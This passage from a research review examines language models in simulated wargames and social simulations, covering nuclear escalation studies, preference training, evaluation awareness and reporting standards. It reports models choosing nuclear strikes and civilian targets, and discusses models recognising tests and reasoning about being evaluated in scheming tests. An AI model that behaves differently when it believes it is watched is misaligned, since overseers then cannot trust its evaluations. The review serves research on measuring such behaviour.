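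A model's place in one ranking was a poor guide to its place in another. Claude was among the least forceful models on escalation, yet it refused arms control cooperation more often than five of the other seven models. That refusal rate may reflect the answer options more than Claude itself, since the only choices were "cooperate" and "do not cooperate". In a small rerun that added "None of the above", models chose it in 14 of 24 arms control answers, and all 14 proposed conditional cooperation.

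An average can also hide inconsistency. DeepSeek was one of the two models that chose nuclear options most often, but 78 percent of its nuclear answers came from prompts to which it gave a non-nuclear answer on another run. Calling it hawkish would leave out this inconsistency. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation and also chose nuclear use most often, so consistency doesn't show that a model is safe.

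Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, instead measured whether models playing nations at war would pick unlawful targets. Drinkall ran 90 simulations with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1, set in three regions of the world to check for regional bias and to see whether the measures held up in different settings. All three models targeted civilian objects, which the law of armed conflict forbids, with breach rates from 16.7 to 66.7 percent. Llama chose an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation and Gemini 0.90. In Payne's study, a later Gemini model was the one that explicitly threatened to destroy the enemy's cities, so a reputation for ruthlessness would have been a poor predictor of Drinkall's results.

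Drinkall also gave strikes a value for simulated civilian casualties, which averaged 16.5 in early turns and 27.7 in late ones. A benchmark made up of separate questions, like Jensen and colleagues', can't detect that kind of drift. Researchers can therefore use long simulations to find a pattern and short questions to test it in many situations with little computation.

### The explanation from preference training

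Payne attributes GPT-5.2's restraint to reinforcement learning from human feedback. If raters reward diplomatic and harmless answers, a model may come to favor de-escalation even in a game where that makes it lose. As evidence, Payne notes that GPT-5.2 tended to limit strikes to military targets, never deliberately chose the top step of the escalation ladder, and wrote down aims such as avoiding "a spiral into actual nuclear employment". Payne also allows that GPT-5.2 may have differed from other models even before this tuning.

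Anthropic and Google also train their models on preferences, yet Claude and Gemini escalated readily. If preference training explains the restraint, the cause would have to be something particular to OpenAI's version, which outsiders can't see. The explanation also fits either outcome, because restraint can be attributed to the training and escalation to pressure overcoming it. To make it testable, someone would have to say beforehand how much pressure should be enough to overcome the training.

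Researchers can test Payne's proposed mechanism on open models whose developers publish the intermediate versions, called checkpoints. The usual stages are a base model that has only learned to predict text, a version trained on example answers, and a version trained on preferences or scored answers. Researchers would run the model from each stage through the same crisis, with and without a deadline. If Payne is right, restraint should appear at the preference stage in the open-ended crisis and shrink under the deadline. If the base model is already restrained, the restraint was learned from its training text.

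Each training stage starts from the model the previous stage produced, so it is hard to tell from a single sequence which stage caused a change. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) addresses this by comparing five training paths. One stops after training on example answers. The others add preference training, training on scored answers, or both, in either order. If a change follows preference training wherever it comes in the sequence, preference training is much more likely to be the cause.

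Three other studies from 2026 compared checkpoints on simpler choices, with mixed results. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) looked for a bias towards harmless options in the OLMo 3 family. In the 32B Instruct model, the bias was flat through the first two stages and jumped at the preference stage. The Think model went through the same stages but did not acquire the bias. Instruct's preference data was based on rankings of chat answers, and Think's on rankings of reasoning quality. So preference training can produce the kind of caution Payne has in mind, but whether it does depends on what is rewarded.

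*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) tested risky choices in the Olmo 3 models and found that neither preference training nor the reinforcement learning after it systematically changed those choices.

The largest comparison is *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026). It covers base, example-trained and preference- or reward-trained checkpoints from seven model families, with copies of each checkpoint playing seven games for 200 rounds. The table gives the average cooperation rate in four of the games when players could see the last 40 rounds, under the payoffs that most favoured cooperation.

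| Game | Base model | After example answers | After preference or reward training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribute to a shared pool | 59.8 percent | 43.2 percent | 42.2 percent |
| Hold back from a shared resource | 68.0 percent | 31.4 percent | 23.6 percent |
| Pay to benefit two others | 54.3 percent | 15.9 percent | 11.7 percent |
| Pay for something everyone gets | 80.6 percent | 51.9 percent | 46.0 percent |

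Tuning made these models less cooperative, and most of the drop came before the preference stage. This counts against any general claim that tuning makes models gentle, although contributing to a pool differs from refraining from a nuclear strike. The base models' higher rates may also partly reflect indifference. In the third game, they cooperated 54 percent of the time, roughly what a coin toss would produce, and this rate was the same whether the total benefit to others was 2.4 times the cost or only 1.1 times.

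Liu and colleagues ran a test close to Payne's deadline. They gave the models identical records of past play and told them either that this was the last round or that another was 99 percent likely. In the shared resource game, the prospect of another round raised restraint by 6 points in base models, 14 after example answers and 25 after the final stage. This resembles Payne's picture of trained restraint giving way when the end is near. But in the shared pool game, the prospect of another round made almost no difference to base models and lowered contributions by 4 points after the final stage.

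Preference training is therefore only a plausible cause of GPT-5.2's restraint. Even a clean result on OLMo in a simulated nuclear crisis would show only that preference training can produce restraint, since OpenAI uses different data and methods.

### Whether the model behaves differently because it is a test

Researchers call a model's ability to recognise a test *evaluation awareness*. In *EvalDetectBench* (2026), Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues gave 12 models a mixture of transcripts from tests and from real use and asked them to tell the two apart. They scored the answers with AUROC, which is roughly the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and each company's newest model scored higher than its older ones. A 2025 study by Needham and colleagues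 had reported up to 0.83 across nine models, and 0.95 on transcripts of models using tools to carry out tasks. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that larger models also recognise tests better.

These scores come from asking the model directly. How often models raise the subject unprompted varies widely. Apollo Research found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being evaluated in up to a third of its runs on scheming tests, and Anthropic reported that the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20 to 80 percent over its training. But in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues Are Delivered* (2026), 11 of 15 models stayed below 5 percent in every condition. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) treats such counts as a lower bound, because a model may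 notice a test without writing that it has.

Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they notice they are being evaluated. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies in which stated awareness correlates with more refusals and inflated safety scores. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews more direct evidence from experiments that alter a model's internal activity or edit its reasoning. In a 2025 experiment by Abdelnabi and Salem, turning awareness up or down changed safety-related behaviour, but the size and direction of the change depended on the model. Knecht and colleagues (2026) inserted or removed statements of awareness in the reasoning of open-weight models and found small effects at most.

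A wargame about State Alpha and State Beta is obviously a game, so the question is how knowing this affects a model's behavior. Li and colleagues point out that a model may behave well because it is being tested, or badly because actions in a simulation have no consequences. If the second is true of Payne's models, the 95 percent figure is evidence about how they play games and much weaker evidence about how they would advise a government.

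A researcher can test for this by presenting the same decision as an exercise and as a live request for advice, keeping every other fact the same, and comparing the choices. Touchent's board game version drew answers from models that had refused the direct question, which shows that the label can matter a great deal. Anthropic reported in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) that Claude models told they were in a simulation discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

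### What a decision-maker can use

"No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," Payne told Axios in *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, but models already advise human strategists. Officials who choose or supervise these models can learn from these studies.

Some findings about AI systems need only one example. Models from three leading companies chose nuclear strikes in a simulated crisis and wrote fluent reasons for them, so an organisation that uses a similar model should plan for advice of that kind. It should also ask the model important questions several times, because Jensen and colleagues show how often the answer changes. Testing a model without time pressure isn't enough to approve it, because a deadline may have changed GPT-5.2's behaviour. Drinkall argues that choosing a model means choosing a level of legal and moral risk. If so, replacing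 one version with the next is the same kind of choice, and the new version needs its own tests.

The percentages don't transfer to other settings. Payne's 95 percent figure comes from 21 games with one scoring system, and the article's closing line, "AI likes nukes (for now)", generalizes well beyond the three models tested. Payne's models also played leaders whose orders took effect at once. People can ignore a real AI adviser, and none of these studies measured what officers do with the advice.

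The results also do not describe the system an agency would install, which has its own instructions, documents and tools. Drinkall does not claim to predict the behaviour of systems adapted for military use, and Jensen and colleagues recommend testing each configured system separately. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* reports promising early results from two simple interventions to control escalation in one small model, and a careless instruction might increase it. The same caution applies to reassuring results. Claude Sonnet 4.5's record of never choosing nuclear use comes from single multiple-choice questions in English.

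A finding about one system is most useful elsewhere as a prediction to check. For example, an agency could use the finding about GPT-5.2 to predict whether its own AI adviser will recommend more force when an officer's request mentions a deadline. It would write down the prediction first, then repeatedly send the installed system pairs of requests that differ only in whether they mention the deadline, using planning problems from its own work.

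## Deciding whether a result is a finding about people

Researchers who make a claim about people need to compare their agents with real people, and how closely the two must match depends on the claim. Suppose half of real managers hold their price after a rival cuts. A simulation in which half the agents hold theirs has the right average, but it may still be wrong about which managers hold. Large real firms might nearly always hold and small ones nearly always cut, while simulated firms of both sizes hold half the time. The simulation may also be wrong about why managers hold, for instance if real managers do so because changing a price list is a nuisance and the agents do so to avoid a price war.

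A simulation can match people at three levels, in their average choices, in the spread of those choices and the differences between groups, and in their reasons. *Behavioural fit* covers the first two levels and *representational adequacy* covers the third. Someone forecasting total sales may need only the average, but a regulator who wants to prevent price-fixing needs to know which firms hold their prices and why.

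### The right average from the wrong groups

Cai and colleagues gave language models a housing survey from an experiment that other researchers had run with people in May 2024, and used 843 of the human respondents for comparison. Each of eight open-weight models completed the survey about 720 times, answering as Democrats, Republicans and Independents who rented, had a mortgage or owned their home outright.

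Real respondents rated their support for an affordable-housing project on a scale from 1 to 4. Support was 0.465 points lower when the project was an eighth of a mile away than when it was two miles away, and the drop was larger for owners than for renters. The models had to reproduce the difference between the owners' and renters' drops, which was −0.285 averaged over the three parties.

Qwen 2.5 14B came closest to the human result, with −0.242, and was the only model to pass the study's equivalence test. The others ranged from −0.150 to +0.133, where a positive number means renters minded the nearby site more than owners did. The test allowed a gap of 0.20 points either way, which is generous for an effect of 0.285. Qwen would have failed with an allowance of 0.10. A researcher without the human data would also have had no reason to choose Qwen over the model that got the direction wrong.

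Qwen's match also falls apart when the parties are separated:

| Party | Owner-renter difference, people | Owner-renter difference, Qwen 2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | −0.194 | −0.181 |
| Republicans | −0.335 | −0.044 |
| Independents | −0.326 | −0.500 |
| Average | −0.285 | −0.242 |

Qwen showed almost none of the difference among Republicans and exaggerated it among Independents, and the two errors mostly cancelled. When Cai and colleagues weighted the parties and types of owner by their shares of the sample, the gap between Qwen and the people grew from 0.04 to 0.11. A campaign that relied on Qwen to find the owners most likely to object would have targeted the wrong party.

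The models reproduced the spread of human answers less accurately than the averages. Cai and colleagues found that among respondents with the same party and housing situation, the typical variance of Qwen's answers was about a tenth of the human figure. For Phi-4 and Gemma 3, every simulated respondent in the group gave the same answer in at least half of these comparisons. To check whether chance differences between samples could explain the mismatch, the researchers also compared two human samples. About 10 percent of answers would have to change to make those samples match, compared with 56 percent to make Qwen's answers match the humans'.

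*LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) calls this tendency the "average persona" and treats it as a limit on the claims a simulation can support. The limit would matter to a planner who wanted to know whether a tenth of the neighbours were angry enough to fight a project, because a simulated group in which everybody mildly objects contains no such people.

Question order caused another problem. Half the respondents saw the nearby site first and half saw the distant one first. The order shifted the owner-renter difference by 0.036 for people and by 0.367 for Qwen. Since Qwen's sessions were split evenly between the orders, its two results can be worked out from the average:

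> nearby site first: −0.242 + 0.367/2 = −0.06
> distant site first: −0.242 − 0.367/2 = −0.43

Simulated owners and renters barely differ in one order, and in the other they differ 50 percent more than real people do. The figure that matched the human one is the midpoint of the two. The human shift between orders is imprecisely estimated, with a 95 percent interval from −0.169 to 0.235, and Cai and colleagues did not directly test whether the model was more sensitive to order than people were.

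In an experiment that varied the questions asked before the housing items, Mistral 7B gave complete answers in all four versions for only 29 of 180 matched simulated profiles, and all 29 were Democrats. A researcher who routinely discarded incomplete replies would have been left with no one from the other two parties.

### Different reasons for the same action

Those comparisons all concern answers, but Kim and Boggust (September 2026) explain why even a perfect match on answers can leave the reasons wrong. One teenager drafts a post about a bad day, worries about who will see it, and deletes it. Another never thinks of posting. The platform records no post from either, but giving teenagers more control over who sees their posts might help the first and would do nothing for the second.

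Social scientists call it *equifinality* when different reasons lead to the same action. It is common wherever people keep their views to themselves. A junior employee may endorse a strategy because disagreeing feels dangerous, while a senior colleague endorses it because it seems right. The same reason can also lead to different actions, as when worries about privacy lead some teenagers to post less and others to overshare. Totals can hide changes too, since a platform's posting rate may stay level for years while the people who post, and their reasons, change completely.

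Kim and Boggust therefore propose a separate standard for the reasons agents give. A simulation is representationally adequate if the agents' transcripts match what members of the population would say in that situation. They judge adequacy for a particular claim, not in general. The same simulated teenagers could be adequate for studying whether fear of a leaked post keeps people quiet but not for studying addiction to the platform.

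A transcript is adequate if it matches how people reason, and faithful if it reports what produced the model's choice. An agent might write what a worried teenager would write while its choice came from a trained habit of caution. Its transcript would be adequate but unfaithful, and a researcher who then changed the platform's privacy settings in the prompt could not expect the agent to react as the teenager would. Another agent's stated reasons might drive its choices but be reasons no teenager has. The faithfulness tests described earlier can't detect this, because they don't compare the agent with teenagers.

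To find out what people's reasons are, Kim and Boggust would combine three sources: whether members of the group recognise the reasons, what earlier research on the setting has found, and how the reasons are distributed across the group. The distribution matters because a simulation could have the right number of frightened teenagers but make the wrong ones frightened. None of these sources is fully reliable. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers would have recognised "they felt soft" as a good reason for choosing stockings, but they chose the pair on the right most often because of its position. An adequate simulation reproduces people's accounts of themselves, including the mistaken ones, so a claim about what causes people's behaviour still needs an experiment on people.

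Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Society Requires Simulating Thought*, want agents to revise a belief when one of the reasons for it changes, for example when a resident who opposes surveillance cameras learns that the community would run them. These changes of mind should be traceable, but the agents needn't be perfectly consistent, since people aren't. A researcher could apply this by changing one fact for both people and agents and checking whether the same reasons appear and disappear in each group.

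### The sunscreen study

Kim and Boggust leave open how to measure adequacy. Pandey and Jajoo (2026), in *Reason-Mediated Behavioral Models for Auditing LLM Social Simulators*, had already tried one approach in July. They showed 94 Indian women descriptions of three invented sunscreens: a cheap herbal one, a dermatologist's one at a medium price, and an expensive Korean one. Each woman rated how likely she was to buy each product, from 1 to 5, and then wrote why, which produced 282 ratings with reasons.

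Language models sorted each written answer into seven categories, such as price, trust in the evidence, and fit with Indian skin and climate. A category got +1 if it was a reason to buy, −1 if it was a reason not to, and 0 if the woman didn't mention it. The language models were not given the ratings. Pandey and Jajoo trained a simple statistical model to predict each rating from the woman's background, her sunscreen habits and the product, and tested it on women it had not been trained on. Its predictions were off by an average of 0.863 points. Adding the coded reasons reduced the average error to 0.625.

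This improvement is less impressive than it looks, because the women wrote their reasons after giving their ratings, and somebody who has just chosen 2 will naturally write down an objection. A code of −1 therefore partly restates the rating. The result shows that the women's explanations fitted their ratings, but it doesn't show that the reasons produced the ratings.

In the more useful test, Pandey and Jajoo replaced the women's reasons with ones a language model predicted from each woman's background, her habits, the product description and the list of categories. They tried this on 30 ratings chosen for their difficulty.

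| Reasons given to the statistical model | Average error on the 30 hard cases |
|---|---|
| The woman's own | 1.278 |
| None | 1.760 |
| Human reasons shuffled between cases | 1.853 |
| Generated by a language model | 2.276 |

Using the generated reasons was worse than using no reasons. It was even worse than ignoring the women and always guessing 3, which can't be off by more than 2 on a scale from 1 to 5.

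Most of the trouble came from the model turning the selling points in the product descriptions, which were advertisements, into reasons to buy. One woman doubted that plant ingredients could protect her skin, which counts as a −1 for natural ingredients. A model that has only the advertisement tends to give a +1, because the advertisement presents the herbs as a benefit. The model also found 62.5 percent of the reasons the women gave, but only 21 percent of the ones it listed were right, which implies that it listed about three times as many as the women did.

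In a related test, another model wrote three responses for each woman and product, as a sceptic, a balanced customer and an enthusiast. Picking the best response in hindsight gave much better predictions than averaging the three, but Pandey and Jajoo found no good way to pick in advance. Choosing the best of several guesses in hindsight always helps, so the improvement is only weak evidence that the model had the right response available. It does suggest that the model can generate a plausible objection more easily than it can tell who holds it.

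All the women in the study were English-speaking, urban or semi-urban, and between 22 and 40, and the comparison of generated reasons rests on only 30 ratings. The "none" row is a harsh baseline because the statistical model had learned to use reasons and then received blanks. Pandey and Jajoo both work for a company, Kairosity, and the study presents their own evaluation method, so it needs outside replication. They warn against using the results for claims about sunscreen buyers.

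### Experts and models in the same war game

The best-known comparison of language models with people in international relations is already out of date. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) recruited 214 people with backgrounds in the military, intelligence, government and academia. They worked in 48 teams to advise the US president in a fictional crisis near the Taiwan Strait. The teams first set rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon, then responded after it misfired and caused Chinese casualties. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o played the same game, with a single model writing a whole team's discussion and then its decisions.

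The two moves offered 21 actions in total. For 16 of them, a statistical test found no significant difference between how often GPT-3.5 and the experts chose the action. The more capable GPT-4 and GPT-4o matched the experts by this test on 10 and 9 actions, respectively. With 48 human teams, such a test misses many real differences, and it usually counts an action that hardly anybody picks as a match.

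Payne later summarised this study as finding the models "significantly more aggressive" than the humans. Lamparth and colleagues themselves wrote that simulated responses "can be more aggressive", and their results depended on the setup. Having the models write a discussion first brought GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 closer to the experts' level of aggression, but it also made all three models choose more actions than the experts did.

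The models did worse on group differences. Lamparth and colleagues described every player on some teams as a strict pacifist and every player on others as an aggressive sociopath, but no model's choices changed significantly. A study that used these models to test whether the make-up of a national security team affects its decisions would have found no effect.

The simulated discussions also differed from the experts'. Simulated players made short statements and rarely disagreed, even when the prompt told them to argue, which Lamparth and colleagues call a "farcical harmony". Li and colleagues raise the same concern about simulated town meetings, where agents may agree only because each gave a safe, middling answer. A simulated team that reaches the experts' decision without arguing has not reproduced how the experts reached it.

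Lamparth and colleagues expected more capable models to hold better discussions, and much more capable models now exist. They have published their code and most of their data, so someone could run current models through the same game at little cost. However, the experts' choices are public, so a current model's training data may include descriptions of them.

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik et al., 2026) has since compared newer models with people, though only with students on graduate policy and business courses in the United States. Groups of students had played countries or organisations in four crises, over Greenland and the Arctic, Taiwan, the Middle East and an American wildfire. In each round, a group made one economic, one security and one political choice from a menu of three to six options. Six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2, chose from the same menus.

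The models matched the students' choices 25 to 54 percent of the time in the first round, depending on the model, and 16 to 33 percent in the second. Picking at random from three to six options would match 17 to 33 percent of the time, so by the second round the models did little or no better than chance.

Solopova and colleagues conclude that models update their strategies differently from people as a crisis develops, but the study's design could also explain the difference. The wildfire exercise, which had the highest agreement, lasted only one round, so it raised the agreement figure for the first round but not the second. The students also discussed the first round's results before choosing again, whereas the published prompt asks the model for both rounds in a single reply, so the models chose their second moves without learning how the first had turned out. And because each role had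 only one student group, we don't know how often two groups would have agreed with each other, which is the most important baseline for judging the models' scores.

The study also coded the models' explanations. Strategic stability and de-escalation was the most common theme and the main argument in 34 to 38 percent of them, while openly adversarial reasoning was rare. Solopova and colleagues think this may limit how well models can represent hard-nosed leaders. However, they report no reasons from the students, so the models' mild tone could distort or accurately reflect how graduate students explain themselves.

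### The case for simulated participants

These failures have to be weighed against the problems of studying people, who are expensive, hard to sample representatively and often unwilling to answer. In 2023 the economist John Horton proposed using language models as simulated economic agents. The same year, *Out of One, Many*, by Lisa Argyle and colleagues, argued that a model given the backgrounds of real respondents can reproduce patterns in their political views. Part of the evidence was a test in which readers tried to tell GPT-3's texts from people's. Difficulty telling them apart is a sign that the texts are plausible, but it doesn't show that the model matches views to the right people.

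Later evidence is stronger. GPT-4's forecasts correlated well with the results of dozens of survey experiments, including unpublished ones. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* also points to a project by Park and colleagues, who interviewed 1,052 Americans for an hour or two each and gave each transcript to a model. The resulting agents predicted their interviewees' survey answers 85 percent as well as the interviewees reproduced their own answers two weeks later. This benchmark accounts for people's inconsistency in their own answers, which most comparisons ignore.

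The same position paper acknowledges that simulations can fail to match people. In one game, each player asks for between 11 and 20 points and gets a bonus of 20 for asking for exactly one less than the opponent. Models almost always asked for 19 or 20, while people's choices were spread out, with a median of 17. The paper also uses the term *alienness* for the problem of matching human behaviour through a process that isn't human, a concern close to Kim and Boggust's. It argues that such problems can be solved, for instance with richer prompts or with models trained on social science data, and that simulations are already useful for pilot studies and exploration.

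A second line of defence uses simulated answers without trusting them. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, separate two ways of working. A researcher can check that a model matches people in one setting and then let it stand in for people in another. Or the researcher can survey some people, simulate many more, and use the people to correct the model. Only the second approach, called *statistical calibration*, comes with any guarantee. In its simplest form, for an average:

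> corrected average = human average − λ × (model's average for the people surveyed − model's average for the larger group)

Suppose 500 people rate a proposal at 2.60 on average. The model predicts an average of 2.90 for the same 500 profiles and 3.00 for 20,000 other profiles from the same population. With the weight λ set to 1, the corrected average is 2.60 − (2.90 − 3.00) = 2.70. The model rates the proposal 0.30 too high, but this bias is in both of its averages and cancels out. The remaining difference of 0.10 is a sign that the 500 people happened to be slightly more hostile to the proposal than the population. The researcher sets λ according to how well the model predicts people, so a useless model gets a weight near zero and barely changes the human average.

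The gains so far are small. Hullman and colleagues describe a study of moral dilemmas in which adding 100,000 simulated decisions to 10,000 human ones was worth at most another 1,275 human decisions. A study of two social surveys found a gain of up to 14 percent. A researcher who has surveyed enough people to estimate the model's bias may also have surveyed enough to do without the model. In principle the method would work for reasons as well as choices, because the share of managers who mention price wars is also an average, but many managers would still need to write down their reasons.

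The least demanding uses of simulations don't require the results to match human data. A simulated pilot can reveal that an instruction is ambiguous or that a questionnaire sends people to the wrong page. It can also suggest a new hypothesis, and if the hypothesis is wrong, the human study that follows will show it.

Using the model to decide which ideas to test on people is riskier. Hullman and colleagues cite Cui and colleagues' replication of 156 psychology and management experiments. Models reproduced up to 81 percent of the main effects, but they also produced significant effects in up to 83 percent of the cases where the human study had found none. If a researcher had 100 ideas, 10 of which would work on people, a model with both of those rates would approve 8 of the 10 good ideas and 75 of the 90 bad ones. About 10 percent of the approved ideas would be good, the same as before the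 screening. Ranking ideas by the size of the simulated effect may work better than a pass-or-fail test, but researchers would have to check how much better against human results in each field.

### Groups described from outside

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants*, later published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, object to using models in place of people at all where identity matters. They argue that the online writing used for training is rarely labelled with its author's race, gender or disability. Where it is, outsiders may well have written it, so a model asked to answer as a blind person draws on what others write about blindness. Training also rewards a model for producing the most likely text, which discourages it from reproducing the disagreements within a group.

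To test whether models answer more like members of a group or like outsiders imitating them, Wang and colleagues recruited 3,200 people covering 16 identities. Some answered as themselves, and others answered as they imagined a member of another group would. Four models then answered in the same roles. On questions about what it is like to have a given identity, the researchers compared the answers on six measures for each model, making 24 comparisons per group. The models were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations in 18 of the 24 for people with impaired vision, 16 for non-binary people, and 23 for White people, perhaps because White people seldom write about being White. Asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 mentioned "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border".

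Wang and colleagues tested models from 2023, and the loss of variety within groups did not appear when the task was to judge whether a message was offensive. But Cai and colleagues found the same loss in later models. The usual response is to give models richer prompts, and the interview-based agents did narrow the differences in accuracy between demographic groups. However, building those agents required interviewing a thousand people, so the simulation extends a human study rather than replacing it.

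Wang and colleagues also have a moral objection that better accuracy wouldn't remove. Researchers have long studied disability by blindfolding sighted people, and others have long spoken for disabled people who could have spoken for themselves. Even a perfect simulation would leave them out. Wang and colleagues accept that simulation may be justified in a pilot, when a human study would cost too much, or when taking part would expose people to distressing material. They also found that using a name such as Darnell Pierre instead of the label "Black man" often brought the answers closer to those of real group members, but didn't make them match.

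### When no human data can exist

No leader has fought a nuclear war against another nuclear power, so nobody can compare Payne's simulated leaders with real ones. *Recalibrating the Compass* (2025) observes that simulations of new social phenomena often lack any human baseline. Some researchers see the ability to simulate such cases as the method's great attraction, and suggest that a good match where human data exist can justify using the model where they don't. Hullman and colleagues reject this, because the model may make different kinds of errors in the new setting that nobody could detect. The argument is weaker still for nuclear crises, because the nearest comparisons with people, by Lamparth and Solopova and their colleagues, found only a partial match.

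It would help to have human experts play Payne's war game. If the models played very differently from the experts, there would be little reason to think they resembled presidents. Similar play would be evidence only that the models resemble people playing a game, who know that nobody will die.

Researchers can test parts of a simulated nuclear crisis against human behavior even if they can't test the whole. People misread signals, concede or refuse to, and make worse decisions under deadlines in many situations short of nuclear war, and researchers can measure this in experiments or find it in the records of conventional conflicts. If human negotiators also became suddenly aggressive near a deadline, as GPT-5.2 did in Payne's simulation, that would give some support to treating the result as a finding about people. The most famous crises are poor tests because the models were trained on accounts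 of them.

Reasons are even harder to check. Kim and Boggust's standard is whether members of the group would recognise the reasons, but very few people have decided whether to use nuclear weapons in a crisis. The remaining evidence is archives, memoirs and recordings, which historians already argue over.

A researcher in this position can still make claims about the models and about whether a theory is internally consistent. Chupilkin takes roughly this view, writing that the main aim is not to show that models mirror human decision-makers or states. The simulation can also reveal possibilities, but it can't show how likely they are, so Payne's 95 percent is not an estimate of how often human leaders would use tactical nuclear weapons. But GPT-5.2's remark about a "madman" window after an accident raises the question of whether a human leader would be tempted to exploit an accident instead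 of explaining it. Historians and officials can investigate that question without trusting the model.

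## Reporting a study and judging someone else's

Readers can apply the tests in the earlier sections to someone else's study only if its authors published enough detail, and few do. In *ODD+LLM*, Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026) checked whether another researcher could reconstruct the main request to the model in 28 published simulations, using each paper and its linked files. No paper gave every detail. For 77 percent of the items about how the software assembles the prompt and turns the reply into an action, the researcher would have had to guess at least something. Nearly all the papers left out how often the model's replies were unusable. One person rated all the papers, so the percentages are rough.

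Downes and colleagues also rebuilt the naming game of Flint Ashery and colleagues, in which groups of agents settle on a shared letter. The original prompt tells the model to act as an outside observer predicting a player's choice, a detail that is in the original paper but easy to overlook. With that prompt, 7 of 20 groups settled on the letter M. When Downes and colleagues addressed the model as the player instead, all 20 groups settled on M, about three times as fast. They used Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the original models might not have reacted this way. Other choices, such as the layout of an agent's memory, made no detectable difference, but 20 runs are too few to detect any but large differences. For example, 7 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 18 to 57 percent.

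### What the proposed standards demand

The closest thing to a general standard is GUIDE-LLM, a checklist for the behavioural and social sciences. More than 80 experts designed it, according to *We introduce GUIDE-LLM* (2026), a news item from LMU Munich. They published it in *Nature Human Behaviour* in July 2026 as *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science*.

*GUIDE-LLM* (Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues, 2026) has 14 core items, including the exact model version and date of access, the settings, the full prompts and any cleaning of the replies. Authors should avoid generic labels such as "GPT-4", so Chupilkin's "Anthropic's Sonnet" would not be specific enough. They should also report how much reasoning effort they requested, but no item covers the resulting reasoning text. The item on transcripts is optional and covers conversations between people and a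 model. The item on training data leakage is also optional, so a study can satisfy every core item without testing for contamination.

ODD+LLM is more detailed. It extends ODD, a template that builders of classical agent-based models have used since 2006 to describe their work. For the main request to the model, authors fill in 15 items, including the prompt's fixed text, how past events appear in it, and what the software does when it can't read a reply.

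Authors can complete both checklists without rerunning their simulation with a different prompt. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) argue that more ambitious claims need more testing. Researchers who are only exploring should show that their result doesn't come from a single prompt, run or model. Those who explain why something happens should also vary the agents' descriptions, memory and interactions, and those who evaluate policies should do the most testing.

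In one experiment, GPT-5.2 played the prisoner's dilemma with a persona that described it as strategic and keen to maximise its payoff. Changing only the format of that persona, for example from prose to a table, moved the cooperation rate by up to 76 percentage points, with 30 runs per version. The same change moved a DeepSeek model's rate by about 1 point. A robustness test on one model is therefore weak evidence about another.

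Taillandier and colleagues' criteria for exploratory work also require repeated runs, reworded prompts and a change of model. Their last criterion, "empirical decoupling/falsifiability", is the vaguest, and a researcher could meet it without checking what the model was trained on.

Kim and Boggust propose three reporting rules for simulations of people. Authors should state what kind of claim they are making and about whom. They should say which evidence supports it. If the claim is about why people act, authors should also keep each scenario, the agent's reasoning and its action together as one record. For example, if a study used a simulation to explain why some teenagers stay silent, those teenagers could then read the records and dispute them.

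Kim and Boggust suggest adding these rules to the author checklists and reviewer guidelines that Puelma Touzel and colleagues have called for. Puelma Touzel's group argues in *Time to Close The Validation Gap in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) that researchers should stop expanding the field and agree on shared benchmarks, open data and reproducible ways of evaluating simulations.

Journal reviewers can also draw on a primer by Abdurahman et al. (2025) in a journal of the Association for Psychological Science, which gives advice, not rules, on judging submissions that use language models. Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026), in *Validating LLMs in social science*, examined papers that use models as measuring instruments in eight leading social science journals, and describe the norms as still emerging. Authors therefore can't rely on reviewers to catch missing information.

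### Where the standards conflict and what they omit

Taillandier and colleagues advise evaluators to judge agents from their recorded actions, without the written reasons, because fluent reasons can make an incoherent decision look sensible. Kim and Boggust want the reasons kept beside the actions. Researchers can do both by saving everything, judging the actions without the reasons, and then comparing the reasons with those of real people if the claim requires it.

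The disagreement over whether simulations can support causal claims is harder to settle. Ye and colleagues would accept a simulation as support for a causal claim if the simulation passes enough tests. Taillandier and colleagues would accept it only when the language model is a limited part of a simulation with explicit rules. They also think current methods cannot support precise numerical forecasts, such as predictions of election results.

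The agents in Chupilkin's games consist of a language model and a prompt. With more testing, the games could meet the standard of Ye and colleagues, but they could not meet the stricter one. The stricter standard makes sense for claims about societies, because nobody can inspect the rule that produced the result. For claims about how the models themselves behave, it would exclude the thing being studied.

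Neither GUIDE-LLM nor ODD+LLM has an item for whether the model gave its reason before or after its action, or for which kind of transcript the authors analysed. But ODD+LLM has an item for the reply format, so a reader could work out the order if the authors copied the format in full. Kim and Boggust call faithfulness an important consideration, but none of their three rules requires a test of it. A paper could follow all three documents and still present reasons that had no effect on the choices.

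### What to publish

The table lists what a study of transcripts should publish, and the mistakes that each item allows a reader to catch.

| What to publish | Errors a reader can catch |
|---|---|
| Full prompts as the model received them, including the record of past turns | Crediting the model with themes that the prompt supplied |
| Exact model version and the dates of the runs | Confusing two versions of a model, or calling a result a prediction when the model may have read it |
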